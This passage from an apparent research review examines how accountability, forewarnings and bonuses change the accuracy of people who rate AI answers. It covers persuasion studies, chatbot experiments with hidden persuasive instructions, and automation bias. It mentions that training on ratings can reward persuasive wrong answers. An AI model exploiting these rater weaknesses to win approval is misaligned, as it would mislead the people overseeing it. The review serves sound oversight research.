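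Evaluators seldom learn whether an answer proved right, whereas the tournament's forecasters received about three accuracy scores a month. Audit items, which have known answers, can provide this feedback. An organiser could score evaluators on those items and also ask how they reached some of their other verdicts, making them accountable for both accuracy and process. In the tournament, individuals accountable for both forecast about as well as those accountable for accuracy alone, and their reasons persuaded readers almost as often as the process group's.

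### More thought about things that don't matter

People who think carefully can also pay attention to irrelevant information. Tetlock and Boettger gave 160 students a description of a student called Robert and asked them to predict his grade average. The researchers said the average at Berkeley was about 3.0, and told the students to predict this if they found nothing useful in the description. Some students learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, which was either 3 or 31. Others also read that he was cheerful, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of people had judged each of these extra details worthless for predicting grades. Accountable students expected to discuss in a recorded interview how they had used the information.

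The table shows how far the predictions were from 3.0, on average. A larger number means that the students drew a stronger conclusion.

| Information about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and more evidence for the same conclusion | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and evidence for the opposite conclusion | 0.18 | 0.08 |

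Irrelevant details weakened everyone's conclusions, which psychologists call the dilution effect, but they weakened the accountable students' conclusions far more. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign that he was emotionally unstable and would therefore get poor grades. Another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial. The pattern was nearly the same in a second task, in which students judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

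Accountability made the students use whatever information they were given, relevant or not, rather than just making them cautious. When they knew only the study hours, they drew conclusions as strong as other students' did, and they drew stronger ones when they had more good evidence.

AI answers contain plenty of material like Robert's tennis. Suppose an answer about a drug gives the wrong dose, along with eleven correct sentences about the drug's history, brand names and storage. Only the dose matters to the patient, but an evaluator preparing for a review may weigh all twelve sentences and conclude that the answer is mostly good. The reviewer could ask her which single fact would change her verdict and whether she has checked it. This might direct her effort better than asking for all her reasons, but Tetlock and Boettger did not test it. A company that tests accountability on its evaluators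 should include wrong answers with a lot of correct padding, because accountability might make evaluators judge these less accurately.

Accountability can also change response bias without changing how well evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, point out that intelligence analysts who are equally good at spotting nuclear weapons programmes may need different amounts of evidence to raise the alarm, depending on which mistake they think their superiors will punish. An evaluator who has to explain every wrong answer she approved, but never a right one she rejected, will sensibly reject more of both. Reviewers should therefore ask evaluators to explain rejections as well as approvals.

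Scoring people also encourages them to manipulate their scores. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if their division's earnings rose from the year before, so they changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. An evaluator who can choose her tasks could raise her accuracy score by picking easy ones. Accountability for process creates a similar problem, because people fill in every box to show how rigorous they have been and have less attention left for the question itself.

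### The verdict that is easiest to defend

The answer easiest to defend may not be the one most likely to be right. If one answer cites four studies and the other gives a plain explanation, an evaluator can point to the studies when a reviewer questions her, even if she never opened them. Tetlock and Mellers cite a 2003 paper by Barber and colleagues as evidence that accountability can make people more susceptible to plausible but wrong reasoning. Barber and colleagues studied investment clubs, whose members had to convince each other before buying. The clubs preferred stocks with good-sounding reasons more than people who invested alone did, but choosing stocks this way did not earn them higher returns.

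People also choose what their own group will accept. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, simulated a meeting about an advertisement with real advertising agency staff from client accounts, research and creative departments. Accountability could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. On a rating project, lawyers might favour the answer that sounds most like a lawyer wrote it, because other lawyers will review their choices.

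Workplace appraisals are probably the closest everyday parallel to rating AI answers, because a manager scores someone's work and may have to explain the score later. Hall and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Klimoski and Inks as evidence that accountability can distort such ratings. Raters who expected to discuss a rating face to face with the person they had rated gave higher ratings and moved towards that person's own opinion of the work. Few people want to explain a low score in person. The evaluator who answers to the AI system's developers could feel the same reluctance, especially if they are proud of the system and will read her ratings.

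Raters who must answer to a superior can give lower ratings instead. In *The social context of accountability* (1994), a thesis at Virginia Tech, 191 women rated how well an interviewer had done her job. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and some expected a reward based on how close their ratings came to the true scores. Half the women were also told that the supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively. Accountable women who knew the supervisor's view gave harsher ratings, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate.

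Accountability is supposed to improve thought when people do not know the view of the person they answer to, but the women who did not know the supervisor's view did not show the expected gains in complexity and accuracy. Knowing the view harmed the thinking of women less when they expected both feedback on their justifications and a reward for accuracy. The thesis had not predicted this result, but it is another small point in favour of combining the two kinds of accountability.

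Accountability has also helped raters. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 students did an office exercise and watched a video simulation of people at work, in two sessions over two weeks. Those who had to justify their ratings rated the workers more accurately than those who did not. This result may differ from the cases of leniency and harshness because raters who have to explain a rating to a neutral researcher have less reason to please anyone.

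### When a stake and an audience compete

Giving evaluators a personal stake in the answers and also telling them to expect a discussion may work less well than giving them a stake alone. In 1987 Leippe and Elkin separately varied students' stake in an issue, whether they expected to discuss it, and the strength of the arguments. Argument strength made the most difference to students who had a stake and did not expect a discussion. Those who expected one tended to take moderate positions, even when they had a stake, and argument strength made less difference to the opinions they gave.

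This seems to contradict Chaiken's first experiment, in which students who expected a discussion read more closely. But the expected discussion was Chaiken's students' only reason to care about the topic, whereas some of Leippe and Elkin's students already had a reason. For those students, the discussion may have added mainly a wish to look reasonable, which Johnson and Eagly called impression-relevant involvement. They may have judged the arguments just as sharply in private but reported milder opinions.

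An organiser could check whether evaluators do the same by comparing how often accountable and unaccountable evaluators use the middle of a rating scale on audit items where one answer is plainly wrong. Reviews are also worth testing first on evaluators with no stake in the answers, such as those judging questions from strangers, because an added motive would do less harm to their judgment.

Time pressure can also keep evaluators from examining arguments carefully. *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (Kruglanski and Freund, 1983) proposed that people stop considering alternatives sooner when they are in a hurry, and later when they fear being wrong. It tested the idea in three experiments with high school students and teacher trainees. An evaluator who expects to be questioned closely on Friday but has three minutes for each item faces both pressures. She might spend the three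 minutes finding a verdict she can defend rather than checking whether it is right.

### Two instructions for the same evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has to compare two AI answers about whether a tenant can leave a one-year lease early because of mould. Answer A confidently says yes and quotes a section of a housing law, but that section applies only to publicly owned buildings. Answer B correctly explains, in plain language, that the tenant must first report the mould and give the landlord time to repair it. The evaluator isn't a lawyer, but she can look up the law.

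One organiser tells her:

> Choose the better answer, then write a few sentences defending your choice. Your team leader will go through it with you on Friday and compare it with her own. She likes answers that quote the law.

The evaluator now knows what her audience prefers, and she has to choose an answer before she explains her choice. She sees the quotation in answer A and chooses that answer. When she writes her defence, she looks for more reasons to prefer A and finds several, since it is detailed and well organised. Her team leader agrees with her on Friday, and the company records the wrong verdict with what looks like a good justification.

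Another organiser tells her:

> Before you choose, note the strongest point for and against each answer, and the one fact that would change your mind. On Friday a housing lawyer will ask you about one of this week's items, chosen at random. We haven't told her which answers we prefer, and she won't tell you which she prefers until you have explained yours. She will ask what you checked, because tenants have lost money by following wrong advice. You can change your choice until then without penalty.

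The evaluator cannot guess which answer the lawyer will favour, but she can expect a question about the quotation. She writes that A depends on whether the section covers this tenant, looks it up, and finds the words about public buildings. Having to name one deciding fact should also keep her from giving A credit for its layout. No experiment has tested this exact instruction, but it tells her about the review before she reads, does not reveal the lawyer's view, and gives her a good reason for the questions. The instruction would work less well on an answer that quoted the right section but overlooked a court ruling from last year, because she would have to know there was a ruling to look for.

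## Warning evaluators that a text is meant to persuade

Reviews and interviews take staff time, but an organiser can warn evaluators with a sentence at the top of the screen. The organiser can tell them that someone wants to change their minds (a warning of intent) or what the text is about and which view it takes (a warning of topic and position). Many warnings do both.

A reader who knows that a company paid for an article can be on her guard, but she can't start arguing against the company's position before she reads the article unless she also knows what it is.

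### What a warning might set off

People may use the time between a warning and a message to prepare objections. A student who hears that a speaker will call for a new exam thinks of the exams she already has, and has several objections ready when the speech begins. Preparing should work best if she knows what position the speaker will take, cares about it and has a few minutes to think.

A warning may also bias an evaluator, so that she dwells on the weak points of each argument and takes anything ambiguous in the worst sense. Existing opinions can bias a reader even without a warning. In an experiment that Wegener and colleagues describe in *Resistance and Persuasion* (2004), people read a message against new nuclear power plants. Some could concentrate and expected the plants to be built nearby, while others were distracted and expected them to be far away. The first group responded more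 to the quality of the arguments, but their thoughts also followed their earlier opinions more closely.

According to the theory of reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966, people value the freedom to make up their own minds and resist when somebody announces a plan to persuade them. They can resist this way without thinking about the topic. For example, a boy who was about to tidy his room may refuse once his father tells him to.

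The consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed another explanation in 1994, that people learn about persuasion tactics over their lives and see a message differently once they recognise a tactic in it. A shopper who notices that a website always has "only one left" stops hurrying. This mechanism would suit an organiser best, because someone who recognises a tactic can discount it and still accept a good argument in the same message.

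Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, warned some people ten minutes before a message and others just before it. Telling people that the message was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive at either time, but telling them its topic and position did so only when the warning came ten minutes ahead. This suggests that people need time to prepare objections to a position, whereas a warning of intent can put them on guard immediately.

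### Students who expected an argument

Petty and Cacioppo tested the idea of prepared objections in two 1977 experiments. In one, students learned that an expert would argue for comprehensive exams and wrote down their thoughts before the message began. After the message, they were more opposed to the exams than students who received neither a warning nor a message. Wood and Quinn, in *Forewarned and Forearmed* (2003), put the difference at 0.74 standard deviations.

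The other experiment produced a difference of almost the same size (0.75). In that experiment, students who got no warning but had to write down their thoughts on the topic beforehand resisted the message about as well as the warned students. The warning seems to have worked by making people think about the topic early. An organiser could get some of this effect without arousing suspicion by asking evaluators to work out their own answer before they read the AI system's. But the students already disliked the proposal, so their early thoughts were mostly objections. Evaluators with no opinion on a topic, such as Portuguese property tax, may have few thoughts to write down.

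In a separate experiment in 1979, Petty and Cacioppo told some students that a recording was designed to persuade them to support changes in university rules, and told others that it came from a journalism class. The recording gave strong arguments for comprehensive exams that would affect only some of the students. The warning of persuasive intent lowered agreement by 1.32 standard deviations among students the exams would affect, but by only 0.17 among the rest.

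In the experiments on relevance, students with a stake had been more willing than others to accept strong arguments. The warning removed this benefit. If it had only made students examine the arguments more carefully, they should have noticed how good the arguments were and agreed more. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *Biased Elaboration*, therefore treat forewarning as a motive for biased thinking. The 1979 experiment used only strong arguments, so it cannot show whether the warned students would have rejected weak ones even more firmly.

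### Agreement before the message, resistance after it

Wood and Quinn carried out two meta-analyses of experiments in which the message opposed people's existing views. One covered 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, and the other covered 17 that measured them after the message. The effects were in opposite directions. The table shows them in standard deviations, with positive numbers where the warning moved people towards the message and negative numbers where it moved them away.

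| | Opinion measured before the message | Opinion measured after the message |
|---|---|---|
| All the main studies | 0.37 | −0.38 |
| Topic affected the participants | −0.31 | −0.92 |
| Topic did not affect them | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Participants listed their thoughts after the warning | −0.02 | −0.64 |
| Another task distracted them after the warning | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Each of the lower rows is based on only two to six studies, and some of those studies are not among the 20 or the 17. The final 0.20 is not reliably different from zero.

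Wood and Quinn favour McGuire and Millman's 1965 explanation of why people move towards a message they have not yet heard. Someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by changing her opinion first, so that nobody can say the speaker changed it. Consistent with this explanation, people shifted most when they expected to lose. They moved by 0.71 when warned of an expert speaker, but did not move towards the message when warned of a speaker like themselves (−0.04). They also moved more when they heard that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive (0.88) than when only the experimenter called it persuasive (0.34).

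These early shifts were shallow. Distraction did not prevent them, and when the experimenter cancelled the message, the warned people's opinions were close to everyone else's again (0.08). The studies with expert sources also tended to use factual topics and to describe the message as highly persuasive, so the effect may not be due to the expert source alone.

A wish to look reasonable probably also plays some part in the shift. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues thought that people moved to the middle of the scale for this reason. Two findings do not fit their explanation. People who knew only the topic, and so had no position to agree with in advance, hardly moved (0.11 in three studies), and people who expected to give their opinions privately moved more than those who expected a public discussion. However, two experiments that varied this expectation directly found larger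 shifts when people expected a discussion (0.87 against 0.29).

The reversal in the first row of the table is less dramatic than it looks because the comparison group changes. Before the message, Wood and Quinn compared warned people with people who had heard nothing. Afterwards, they compared them with unwarned people whom the message had persuaded. Seven studies also compared people who got both the warning and the message with people who got neither, and those who got both agreed with the message slightly more (0.21). If the opinion of people who got neither is zero, warned people stood at about 0.37 before the message and 0.21 after it, while unwarned people stood at about 0.59 after it. These figures come from different sets of studies, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a warning usually weakens a message without cancelling it. About 65% of unwarned people agreed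 with the message more than the average warned person did.

When people had a stake in the topic, a warning moved them away from the message even before they heard it and had a large effect on them afterwards. In studies that varied relevance, a warning had almost no average effect on people without a stake. In one of these studies, by Apsler and Sears (1968), the warning hardly changed the opinions of students with a stake (−0.17), but students without one agreed considerably more if they had been warned (1.13). Five of the six studies that measured opinions after the message found more resistance among people with a stake, though the size of the effect varied widely.

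Resistance also seems to require thinking. People who listed their thoughts after the warning resisted strongly, while distraction removed the warning's effect. In three studies on topics that mattered to the participants, a gap of 2 to 10 minutes between the warning and the message increased resistance by 0.34. A warning may be of little help to an evaluator who then has three minutes to judge a long answer.

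If reactance explains the resistance, warnings of intent to persuade should produce the most. After the message, however, warnings of intent (−0.45), of topic and position (−0.42), and of all three (−0.39) produced about the same resistance. Wood and Quinn treat this as evidence against reactance, but they could not rule it out because few of the experiments had measured what people felt.

They also found that the strength of a message's arguments did not significantly change the effect of a warning, so there was no sign that warnings made people scrutinize the arguments better. This evidence is weak because it compares studies on different topics, but it fits the 1979 experiment.

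### Two experiments with chatbots

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning on 3,208 Americans in two studies. Participants gave their opinion on a political topic, talked with a chatbot instructed to change it, and then gave their opinion again. The first study used GPT-4.1 and was about housing. The second used Grok 4.5 and covered 15 issues, such as the minimum wage and the death penalty. The chatbot argued against each person's view, or in a randomly chosen direction if the person was near the middle of the scale.

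Before the conversation, some participants read a short general warning that AI systems can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can make honest mistakes, and can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate by presenting information selectively. In the second study, another group also learned which position the chatbot would argue for.

The warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people the chatbot's position as well made no detectable difference (p = 0.86). In absolute terms the reduction was modest, at about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Unwarned people moved by 8.4 points on average, though this varied a great deal between topics. The 2-point reduction is less than 48% of 8.4 because the two averages weight the topics differently.

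Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. The small drop makes a large loss of trust unlikely, but someone could still trust AI in general while doubting every claim in a particular conversation.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two notices in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults. The experiment ran in late July 2026, just before a European Union rule took effect that requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with the same chatbot for two to six rounds. The researchers told the chatbot to win support for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide this aim.

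A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with an official "AI-generated" label, and a banner that stayed on the screen during the conversation. The rest also saw the label, but their card added that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", named the position, quoted the instructions and revealed that the chatbot would hide its goal. Everyone who got a card had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds.

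Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the full disclosure. The researchers could rule out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. They estimated that the disclosure made the rise smaller for all 60 policies.

Nearly everyone who saw only the label remembered it, but they learned little from it because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Evaluators on a rating project also know that a machine wrote the answers, so reminding them would probably have no effect.

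The disclosure made people more aware that someone had tried to persuade them (by 0.7 points on a 7-point scale) and more likely to report arguing back in their heads (by 0.5 points), but it did not reliably make them angrier. These results fit recognition of a tactic better than reactance, although people answered these questions after giving their final opinion, so the answers cannot establish what caused the change. The experiment also could not separate the effects of the several kinds of information on the full card. Learning that the chatbot would hide its goal may have mattered more than learning what the goal was.

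In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size from a headset. After the researchers told them about the sensing halfway through, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards it about as much as before. The disclosure always came at the halfway point, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings. Whatever the cause, the ratings did not track opinion change, so an organiser should not judge a warning by asking evaluators whether they feel less easily persuaded.

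A more serious limit of the experiments by Orchinik and Rand and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr is that they measured how far people's views moved on political issues where both sides have reasonable arguments. A smaller shift doesn't mean that someone's view is right. The UK chatbot was supposed to argue from facts, so some participants may have resisted persuasion by dismissing accurate information. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people "more discerning rather than more generally skeptical".

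### What warnings do to belief in true statements

Research on false news offers a better test, because some of it measured belief in both true and false items. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, showed Americans a general warning about misleading articles on social media and then asked how accurate various headlines were. The warning lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Tagging particular false headlines "Disputed" or "Rated false" lowered belief in those headlines without affecting belief in untagged ones.

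Advice on how to spot false news has given more encouraging results. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*, tested tips modelled on a Facebook campaign. The tips reduced belief in both mainstream and false headlines, but more so for the false ones. The gap in belief between the two grew by 26.5% in a representative American sample and by 17.5% among highly educated people in India. In a mostly rural part of northern India, the tips had no effect. The wider gap is a good sign, though it can also appear when people simply become stricter about all headlines.

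*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false statements, but also in true ones.

Warnings can backfire, and research on videos shows this perhaps most clearly. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow told people that computers can now produce realistic videos of politicians saying things they never said. This made people more likely to call any video fake, including real ones, and did not help them spot manipulated videos.

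Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) found the same problem in games that teach players how manipulators work. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, they reanalysed five earlier studies using signal detection methods. When the true and false items were comparable, the games led players to call more items false but did not make them better at telling true from false.

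A warning can even create a bias in someone who had none. Wegener and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which people read a message from a likeable or a dislikeable source. Some were told not to let anything except the message influence them. The likeable source swayed careless readers, and the instruction removed that bias. Careful readers showed no bias without the instruction, but with it they agreed more with the dislikeable source, because they corrected for an influence that was not there. A warning about polished writing might likewise lead an evaluator who already judges answers by their content to mark down a right answer because it is well written.

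More specific training has helped people judge both good and bad messages better. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught people to check whether the authority in an advertisement was a genuine expert on the product. Advertisements with false authorities then became less persuasive, and those with real ones became more persuasive. An organiser wants both effects. The training taught people when to trust a message as well as when to doubt it, whereas a general warning gives them only a reason for doubt.

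A surface test of this kind would still be of limited use against an AI system that can fabricate an endorsement from a real expert. Evaluators would need to test the content, for example by checking whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. The people in these experiments judged headlines, videos and advertisements, mostly in a few seconds and often without looking anything up. Evaluators who can open the sources have more to gain from being on their guard, because suspicion may lead them to check. A trial that measures both d′ and c could show whether suspicion does this or just makes them reject more answers.

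### When every item carries a warning

Participants in the chatbot experiments saw one warning and had one conversation. An evaluator who judges 60 answers a day would see the same banner 300 times in a five-day week. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of their disclosure might weaken as people get used to it, but they did not test this.

Computer security research offers some evidence on how people respond to repeated warnings. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with warnings about the permissions that phone apps ask for. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when their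 appearance kept changing.

Changing a banner's colour may make an evaluator look at it again, but it gives her nothing new to think about. A banner on every item also cannot help her decide which items to doubt. If one answer in ten is wrong, most of her checks will show that the warning was unnecessary, and she may reasonably stop checking.

Warnings would be more informative if they appeared only on suspicious answers, assuming the organiser can identify these. But evaluators may then assume that someone has checked the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate than when no headlines carried them. An automatic checker that flags AI answers with broken links would probably also make wrong answers with working links look more trustworthy.

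An organiser could instead give the warning at the start of a session and base it on a recent mistake. If several evaluators accepted a program that failed on an empty file, the next day's warning could show that program and explain where it went wrong. Using new mistakes would keep the warning from becoming repetitive, and each would show evaluators something to check. They would need a minute to read and absorb the warning before the first task appears, since distraction after a warning seems to remove its effect.

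Such notices can also narrow what evaluators check. After reading about empty files, they may test for little else. The audit items should therefore include errors that no recent notice has mentioned, so that the organiser can see whether evaluators have become better at finding mistakes in general or only the kinds described in recent notices.

### What an honest warning could say

The researchers in the 2026 experiments could truthfully tell people that the chatbots had instructions to persuade. In ordinary rating work, the answers usually come from a system with no such instructions. An organiser who told evaluators that the answers were meant to fool them could not support the claim, and evaluators who found out would have reason to distrust the next warning.

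An organiser can truthfully say that training on ratings rewards any answer that people approve of, right or wrong, whether or not the system has anything like an intention. Orchinik and Rand's general warning was fairly close to this, but it also mentioned manipulation. Nobody knows whether describing the incentive alone would have as much effect.

Some projects ask a system to argue for a wrong answer to see whether evaluators can catch it. The organiser could tell evaluators that some tasks will include such arguments, without saying which tasks.

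The notice could also include the actual error rate. Suppose experts checked a random sample of last month's answers and found serious errors in 15%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rule from Peh and colleagues sets the threshold for rejecting an answer at nearly six to one (0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7), compared with nine to one when 90% of answers are right. Few evaluators will do this calculation, but seeing the error rate should still discourage them from rejecting half of what they read. The rate has to come from ordinary answers, because audit items often contain far more errors.

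Quinn and Wood (2004) advise in *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals* that a warning meant to build resistance should point out the threat to people's opinions, avoid threatening their self-image, encourage them to think about specific aspects of the issue, and reach them when nothing else is distracting them. Stressing how gullible people are may make them give in early to save face. A notice that this system fools most experts could have that effect, since people's opinions in the older experiments moved furthest towards a message when they expected it to be irresistible.

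Sagarin and colleagues, however, found that people resisted deceptive advertisements most when the researchers had shown them that they were vulnerable themselves. The two findings may be compatible, because people who learn that they are easy to fool can protect themselves only if they also know what to check. An organiser could privately show each evaluator which audit items she got wrong and immediately teach her how to find the errors.

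A notice for evaluators who judge one answer at a time might read:

> This system learns from ratings, so its wrong answers can sound as good as its right ones. In last month's random check, 15 answers in 100 had a serious error, most commonly a source that did not support the claim. Before you read each answer, write down what you already know about the question. Then find the claim that matters most and open its source. Rejecting a good answer is as serious a mistake as accepting a bad one.

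Writing down what she knows gives the evaluator something to compare the answer with, as in the 1977 experiments, but the notice does not tell her to look only for objections. The source check can count for or against an answer. The notice's last sentence matters because evaluators may take any warning as a hint that the company wants more rejections. No experiment has tested this wording, and the notice would help little when an answer's sources are sound but its conclusion does not follow from them.

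When evaluators choose between two answers from the same system, the first two sentences give them no reason to prefer either answer. Only the instructions to recall what they know and open the source could help them choose correctly, so an organiser might test those instructions without any warning.

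## What accountability and pay do when the advice comes from a machine

Some evaluators work with a second AI system that checks the answers they are judging. It may mark doubtful claims, suggest a verdict or fill in a label for them to confirm. This saves time, but it also lets them rely on the system instead of their own reading.

Much of the early research on this problem comes from aviation, where psychologists studied what people do when a computer that is usually right makes a mistake. They call over-reliance on such a computer automation bias, and they distinguish two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the computer did not report it. A commission error is following the computer's wrong advice without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information.

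Suppose an evaluator reviews answers using a tool meant to highlight false claims. If the tool doesn't highlight an invented court case and she misses it too, she makes an omission error. If it highlights a correct date and she rejects the answer without checking the date, she makes a commission error.

### When accurate gauges were in view

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

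The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the accurate instruments were on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

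These students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid. Taking a similar tool away from evaluators might therefore prevent some errors but cause more errors of other kinds.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Cummings (2006) suggests in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that people can come to treat a computer as another member of the group and pass responsibility to it as they would to a colleague.

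In a further experiment, Skitka tested whether having a human colleague would reduce errors. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, a pilot handled the controls while a co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students who worked alone. The multiplication problems kept the co-pilots busy, so the experiment does not show whether a second person with no other task would have reduced errors.

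The same experiment compared several ways of getting people to check. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no detectable effect on errors. Students told in training that they must verify each instruction averaged 3.31 commission errors out of six, not reliably fewer than the 3.84 among students told only that they could. Students who were also taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, averaged 2.59. Even this training did not reduce omission errors. It may be easier to remember to check an instruction that has just appeared than to look for a problem when the screen shows nothing unusual.

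### Accountability in the cockpit

If people pass responsibility to a machine, having to explain their decisions might make them take it back. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with the same kind of flight simulation. According to Cummings, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and did better overall. The overall improvement is encouraging because the aid in these simulations was usually right, so participants who had simply stopped trusting it would probably have done worse on the events where it was right.

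The benefit came from accountability for overall performance or for accurate decisions. Accountability for other things, such as speed, may not have the same effect. An evaluator who has to explain why she finished only 40 items today has a reason to accept the tool's suggestions faster.

Results from professional pilots are less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But in a later analysis of the same data, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

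That correlation is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups. A conscientious pilot may feel accountable and check his instruments whatever the researchers told him. Having checked everything may also make a pilot more likely to say that he felt accountable. And researchers who search for other patterns after their main comparison has failed are more likely to find one by chance.

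The same caution applies to two other papers. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, report less automation bias among people who "perceived themselves as accountable". Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly. Both papers share several authors with the pilot study and use similar cockpit tasks, so they may not independently confirm it.

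Perhaps the instruction had little effect on the pilots because they already answer for their flying every day, whereas most students have never had to justify how they read a gauge. If so, telling a hospital pharmacist that someone will review her ratings might also have less effect than telling a newcomer.

Accountability may matter most when an automated decision aid is often wrong. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, Shah and Bliss (2017) asked 52 students to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only if they were not held accountable. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the accountable groups.

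Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a resource-management game with a computer-controlled partner. Half were told they would be interviewed afterwards, and half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores, even though no researcher supervised the game. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, appears to describe the same experiment. The experiment did not test whether people catch errors, and those told that nobody was collecting data may have thought the game did not count.

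Wilkins reviewed earlier work and found only two published studies of accountability with automated aids, the 2000 study and one by Shah and Bliss. Both were about monitoring a machine. He also noted that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last. The aids in the flight simulations gave short instructions, whereas a language model can also produce arguments for its advice.

### How a bonus can reward following the machine

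Paying people for right answers may not make them check an AI system's advice. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Thinking Pays Off* that ordinary bonuses can make it rational to follow the advice even when a person would do better alone. A right answer earns the same bonus whether the person works it out or copies it, and copying takes less effort.

In their model, a person earns $\gamma$ for a right answer and loses $\beta$ for a wrong one. Solving the task herself costs her effort worth $\lambda$. If $P_{AI}$ is the chance that the AI system is right and $P_H$ is the chance that she would be right alone, she does best to follow it whenever

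$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}.$$

Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving the task takes effort worth 1p to her. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. If she would be right 80% of the time alone, she should follow any system that is right at least 63% of the time. Even if she knows exactly how reliable she and the system are, she might choose the worse answer because the extra accuracy is worth less to her than the effort of solving the task.

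The formula suggests two remedies. An organiser can raise the reward or the penalty, which makes the effort matter less by comparison. The organiser can instead pay a bonus $\theta$ for right answers that people reach without the system. Setting $\theta = \lambda / P_H$, which is 1.25p in this example, removes the problem.

Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, participants saw the AI system's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. One group earned 6p for each right answer. A second earned 3p for each right answer, plus 3p if they had classified the photograph themselves. A third also earned 3p for each right answer, plus 6p if they had classified the photograph themselves and the system's confidence was low.

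| | Ordinary bonus | Bonus for solving any photograph | Bonus only where the AI system was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the system's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve it but gave the system's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Right answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the system | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

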